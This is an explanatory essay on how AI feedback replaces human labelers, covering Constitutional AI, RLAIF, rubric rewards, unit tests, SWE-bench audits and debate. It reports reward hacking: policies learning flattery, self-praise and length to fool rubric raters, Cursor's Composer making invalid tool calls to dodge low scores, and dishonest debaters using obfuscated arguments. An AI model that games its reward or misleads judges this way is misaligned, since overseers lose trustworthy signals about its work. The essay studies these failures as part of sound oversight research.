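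Personalization removes the need for a group preference on many questions. Each of the three labelers in the cycle could have a policy that gives their own favorite. Because each user provides only a few labels, the methods that Halpern and colleagues describe estimate what a user wants from patterns shared with other users. Personalization can settle disagreements over tone, length and format, but it cannot determine what a user wants when the user hasn't decided. It also gives a user with false beliefs more answers that support those beliefs, and Halpern and colleagues report calls to limit personalization for this reason.

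Separate policies also don't help when people have to live with the same decision. Conitzer and colleagues compare personalization to a group of friends splitting up to eat at different restaurants. A government that uses one system to handle everyone's benefit claims cannot give each person a separate policy, and helping someone harass a neighbor also affects the neighbor.

Such cases call for a democratic procedure. Developers could draw a representative sample of the people affected, give them time to deliberate, and publish the voting rule before anyone votes. Reward models already apply a voting rule that nobody chose, and Conitzer and colleagues propose making the rule an explicit step in training instead. The procedure would settle who decides and how their disagreements are resolved, and it would give the losing side a reason to accept the result. In the example of the 23 voters,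 whoever picks the rule after seeing the votes can pick the winner, so the rule has to be public and fixed in advance.

No electorate can vote on every response, so a vote would have to cover general principles or a small sample of cases, and a model would still have to extend the result to new prompts. A vote also can't settle factual questions. Citizens can decide whether a chatbot should give out the maximum dose of a painkiller, but not what dose damages the liver.

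## Can AI raters, automatic tests or debates take the labeler's place?

Once a group has agreed on written principles, a language model can apply them to far more responses than people could read. AI feedback means labels or scores that come from a model instead of a person. Other proposals replace the labeler with an automatic test, such as running a program to see whether it works, or with a debate, in which two models argue against each other and a judge decides.

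### Labels from written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles for choosing the less harmful of two responses. One was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

For each pair of responses, they drew a principle at random and put it, the conversation and the responses into a multiple-choice question for a language model. The model's probabilities for A and B, rescaled to sum to 1, became the label. If it gave A 0.6 and B 0.2, with the rest on other words, the label was a 75 percent preference for A. Training on these probabilities worked much better than training on only the choice of A or B.

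The model produced 182,831 harmlessness labels, which would have taken people about 9,100 hours at three minutes each. The researchers combined them with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, fitted a reward model to both sets and trained a policy against it. Crowdworkers found this policy less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human labels. The crowdworkers who supplied them had often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", while the researchers told the people judging the final policies to prefer refusals that gave reasons. But this mismatch also shows an advantage of written principles. A developer who changes a principle can have a model relabel every pair instead of asking people to label them all again.

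Written principles did not prevent overoptimization. After too much training, the policy became overly harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. They had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group of people should revise them.

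### Do AI labels work as well as human ones?

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. At those prices, labeling one comparison for each game of chess AlphaZero played would cost $2.6 million with a model and $29.5 million with people.

Google's PaLM 2 supplied the AI labels, and people evaluated the policies.

| Result of the human evaluation | Starting policy | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
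|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting policy's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting policy's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpful replies, which is statistically a tie.

The AI labels for summaries matched human labels 78 percent of the time, slightly more often than people had agreed with each other in Stiennon and colleagues' project. The AI figure is probably too high, because Lee and colleagues tested only summary pairs on which the human labeler had been highly confident. Agreement was also lower with smaller raters, falling to 62.7 percent for the smallest version of PaLM 2.

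Some errors of AI raters are easy to remove. Small models in particular tend to favor a response because of its position in the prompt, so researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results. If a model gives response A a 70 percent chance of being better when A comes first and 50 percent when it comes second, the average is 60 percent. This works because the order of the responses has nothing to do with their quality. Length bias is harder to handle because changing the length of an answer also changes its content.

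The researchers also sampled several explanations and verdicts from the same model and averaged them. Agreement with the human labels fell.

AI raters can also remove most of the delay. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues dropped the reward model and had a language model rate every response during reinforcement learning. The score was

s = Σ i × P(i)

where i runs from 1 to 10 and P(i) is the probability that the rater gives to that rating. A rater that splits its probability evenly between 7 and 8 therefore gives a score of 7.5. People preferred the resulting summaries 60 percent of the time over those from a policy whose reward model had learned from the same rater's labels.

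When an AI rater scores the policy's responses during training, the policy gets a judgement of every response almost as promptly as AlphaZero gets its game results. But the rater stays the same throughout training, so the policy can learn to exploit its errors, as it would with a frozen reward model.

### What the rater brings with it

Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias", while AI labels tend to have less noise and more bias. Human labels have low bias only by comparison, since labelers also share a preference for long, confident answers. Still, labelers have different histories, while one model's labels all come from the same parameters.

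*Skywork-Reward-V2* measured how much a reward model improved when public preference data, filtered in different ways, was added to a small, carefully checked set. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points over no filtering. With human filtering, the score was 2.3 points above that of the starting reward model. Showing the language models similar examples that people had labeled raised the score by 0.9 points over filtering by language models alone.

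Human annotators also needed help, as a separate test showed. They raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer to the question required, and by 3.2 points when they could also use search engines, code execution and AI assistants. Most of the benefit of human labels therefore depended on annotators having the means to check the answers. These tests covered only the first of eight rounds, and today's language models may be better raters than those the researchers used in 2025.

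A modest number of careful human labels could then guide a much larger automatic process. The researchers trained one reward model only on human-verified pairs and used it to help select 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million pairs without such selection had failed to improve on the starting model. The automatic process saves a great deal of human work, but any mistake the annotators shared can spread through millions of selected pairs.

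Reward models also take some of their values from the language models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines ten leading reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The same developer had trained two of them, one on each base, with the same preference labels. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama version favored variations of "Freedom".

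To test the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical labels and settings. The gap between them narrowed early in training but remained after 77,000 comparisons, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000. A reward model based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000. The tests used one-word answers, so they don't show how much the difference would matter in a long response.

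Human labels can at least bring the two reward models closer together. If an AI rater supplies the labels, its own tendencies also enter the data. If the rater and the reward model come from the same model family, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

AI raters don't provide the missing standard either. Suppose a model gives one letter of condolence a 60 percent chance of being better than another. This could mean that 60 percent of people would prefer it, or that nearly everyone would prefer the same letter and the model has too little information to tell which. In Conitzer and colleagues' example of the 23 voters, an AI rater could pick B every time, but this would only hide the choice of a voting rule.

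### A rubric for every prompt

A general principle such as "be helpful" leaves much of the judgement to the rater. Developers can narrow it down with a rubric, a list of specific criteria for answering one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 items for questions in medicine and science. The models worked from reference answers, which stood in for expert guidance. In one version of the method, a rater checks each item separately and the reward is

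r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a common pitfall counted 0.9.

Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain. A rubric might treat advice to call an ambulance as essential, a question about other symptoms as important, plain language as optional, and false reassurance as a pitfall. A response that meets every criterion except asking about other symptoms scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. One that fails only to mention the ambulance scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. The weights rank the two correctly, but the second still earns about two thirds of the maximum reward despite a potentially fatal omission.

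Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from a version without fixed weights, in which the rater read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| Source of the reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
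| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A model could therefore write rubrics about as useful as people's if it had a good answer to work from. Without one, its rubrics were barely more useful than a rating against a reference answer.

The test favored the rubric method, because GPT-4o mini scored the responses during training and also graded the final policies. A policy that learned to exploit this rater's errors during training could also have received higher final grades for them. A multiple-choice science test with an answer key gives better evidence of real improvement. On that test, a policy trained with the rubric method was up to 7 percent more accurate, in relative terms, than one trained on overall ratings.

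*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways such training can go wrong. A rater may accept a response that doesn't meet a criterion, or the rubric may leave out something important. To tell these apart, the researchers trained a policy against one rater and evaluated it with three stronger models from different families. Stronger raters greatly reduced the rating errors but didn't eliminate them. They also didn't solve the problem of omissions from the rubric, as judges given the rubric preferred the trained policy while judges without it preferred the original model.

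A rubric for the chest pain question might not mention invented references, for instance, because its writer didn't expect any. A policy could then meet every criterion and support its advice with a study that doesn't exist. The policy can also manipulate the rater directly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the tricks that policies learn when a language model checks the rubric. Similar tricks work on people, so replacing the labeler does not remove the incentive to manipulate.

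### Proofs and unit tests

If a rubric has only one criterion and a program can check it, the result is a verifiable reward. A clear example is a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Checking a proof usually takes far less computing than finding one, and the same proof gets the same verdict every time, regardless of how elegantly it is worded.

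A proof checker can therefore support training on a scale that human labels cannot. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

A person or a model still has to translate the theorem into the checker's language, and the translation can be wrong. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Anyone who forgets this may write that a − b + b always equals a, which is true in ordinary arithmetic but false in Lean. With a = 3 and b = 5, the left side is 0 + 5 = 5. The checker would correctly reject any proof of the written statement, but the person meant a different one. This mismatch can't arise in chess, because the rules themselves define what counts as a win.

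Checking against a known answer leaves more room for error. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Rewarding the answer alone would reinforce this method, which usually fails on other fractions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that combines answer checks with rubrics that penalize faulty steps even if the final answer is right.

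A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If the only test of a sorting function uses the list 3, 1, 2, a function that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. More tests make it harder for a wrong function to pass, but no finite set covers every input. Wen and colleagues saw this risk in policies that had only two simple tests to pass.

### When the tests are wrong

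Unit tests can also reject programs that work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a programming benchmark. In each problem, a model receives a real issue from an open-source Python project and must change the code to resolve it. The change must pass tests that the original code fails, and tests that check that everything else still works.

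OpenAI had already tried to remove faulty problems in 2024, when it had three experienced engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. The audit covered 138 of those 500 that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent).

OpenAI chose these problems because a model struggled with them, so the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But the 82 faulty ones alone make up 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems.

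In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features missing from the description. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed because of the other two.

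The audit also found signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. To pass the tests for one of them, a solution needed a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not clearly require. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned the name from the project's release notes.

SWE-bench Verified measures finished models, but the same faults would matter if developers used such tests as rewards. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same problem, say 16. If a faulty test rejects all of them, none looks better than the rest, so the policy learns nothing and the computation is wasted, but little harm follows. If one attempt passes because the model happens to guess the name of a function, training rewards the guess and penalizes the other 15, which may include better solutions.

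OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems too. Both benchmarks came from people who knew the risks and tried to avoid them, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the faults.

Tests still greatly reduce human work. Suppose engineers spend ten hours writing and checking the tests for one problem, and policies attempt it 10,000 times. Each verdict then takes 3.6 seconds of human time, compared with three minutes for a summarization label. The engineers can also fix a faulty test once and rerun it on every earlier attempt. But the policy cannot learn from the tests what the engineers forgot to include, just as it cannot learn from labels what the labelers overlooked.

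### Rewards from measured consequences

Most of what people want from a language model can't be checked against a known answer. Silver and Sutton propose extending automatic rewards to these tasks by measuring what happens in the world after the model acts. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward could depend on heart rate, sleep and steps walked. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it could depend on exam results. They expect such rewards to avoid the limit on performance that comes from raters judging answers before seeing their consequences.

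Someone must still choose what to measure. Even with an accurate step counter, a policy rewarded for users' steps might give bad advice, such as telling someone with an injured knee to walk 20,000 steps a day. A measurement may also stop being accurate once a policy is rewarded for it. Persuasion doesn't affect a thermometer, but a policy rewarded for a higher reading could suggest moving it next to the radiator. Cursor's Composer learned to avoid poor scores by making invalid tool calls, even though its reward depended on what happened in real programming sessions.

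Silver and Sutton anticipate the objection and suggest that a neural network could combine many measurements into one reward, and that the user's feedback could adjust how they are combined. If the user complained of knee pain, the network would give less weight to step count and more to pain. A few human judgements could then control a very large number of automatic rewards.

This would save human effort, and it seems the most promising way to use measurements when the goal belongs to one person. But it still relies on human judgement, because the user's satisfaction now determines whether the measurements are the right ones. A user who enjoys flattery could approve a bad combination of measurements, and some harms appear too late for a complaint to prevent them. For shared goals, people must also agree on how much each measurement counts. Patients, doctors and insurers could accept the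 same figures for a hospital's waiting times, survival rates and costs and still disagree about how to weight them. The voting problems that arise with preference labels would then apply to the choice of reward.

### Debate between two models

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a different use of competition, in which two copies of a model answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser −1, so the game is zero-sum, like chess, and the model can train by playing against itself.

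"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person who asks where to go on vacation. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The model that proposed Alaska objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person might not have thought of the passport. In ordinary RLHF, the model that proposed Bali would have had no reason to mention it.

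Debate could also let people judge work that is too long for them to check. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is wrong. The critic says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After about ten rounds, only one step remains for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play, a judge who can check only simple claims could in principle settle far harder questions, including who would win certain board games.

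The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The critic in the example has to know which half contains the error. But a dishonest model might produce an argument in which every part looks plausible, and an honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the flaw. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a version of the game in which an honest debater can win without needing much more computation than its opponent. The proof assumes that small errors in the intermediate estimates do not change the answer too much, which may not hold for real arguments.

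### How accurate are the judges?

The first experiment by Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, could see only six pixels of each picture. It identified 59.4 percent of the digits when the pixels were picked at random and 88.9 percent when two debaters took turns choosing them.

Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models that had read a long story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges had not read the story, but they could see which quotations a program had confirmed. Human judges chose the correct answer 88 percent of the time and weaker language models 76 percent, compared with 60 and 48 percent without help. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, whereas Wen and colleagues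 found the opposite when a single model argued for its own answer.

The confirmed quotations probably contributed to this result, since they gave judges a fact that neither debater could change. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models as judges. Debate again helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In mathematics, coding and logic, where everyone had the same information, the results were mixed, and a judge sometimes did as well or better by answering the question without a debate. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the researchers randomly assigned that adviser a correct or incorrect answer.

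Both studies mainly used existing models, with little or no training through debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used self-play to train models to win debates. Their judges, also language models, answered reading questions more accurately after the debaters had this training, but did not improve in the same way when the researchers trained a single adviser to persuade them. This supports the idea that an opponent makes persuasion more informative, though only for one kind of task.

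*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate under harder conditions, asking people with strong prior beliefs to judge claims about COVID-19. The judges were about 10 percent more accurate after a debate than after advice from a single model. The benefit was smaller for people skeptical of mainstream views, so debate reduced the effect of prior beliefs without removing it.

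*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates how often oversight succeeds when a model is stronger than its overseer. In a debate game, the estimated success rate was about 52 percent when the model was 400 Elo points stronger, an advantage that would give a chess player an expected score of 91 percent. The rate fell further as the gap widened. These figures come from a simplified game, but they suggest that debate may become less reliable if a policy improves much faster than its judge.

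### A game whose winner depends on a judge

Debate resembles AlphaZero's training more closely than ordinary RLHF does, because when one player improves, the other faces a stronger opponent. But a judge decides who won, as in the minimax-winner method.

If the judge sides with the honest debater with probability p, that debater's average reward is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If a debater receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, then at the 88 percent accuracy of Khan and colleagues' human judges, an honest debater averages 0.76 and a dishonest one −0.76. But if most judges hold a misconception about some questions that the debate fails to correct, and they side with the honest debater only 40 percent of the time, the honest debater averages −0.2. Training then favors lying on those questions, however accurate the judges are on the rest.

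Debate is also expensive if people judge it, because they take longer to read a debate than two short responses and still produce only one verdict. Developers can replace the people with a language model, but then the verdict depends on the same inherited values and shared errors as other AI feedback.

Debate helps most when people disagree because they lack information. If one of two condolence letters gets the widow's name wrong, a debater can point that out and any judge can confirm it. If both letters are accurate and one is warm while the other is restrained, the debaters can give reasons for each style, but the judge still has to decide which letter the widow would rather receive.
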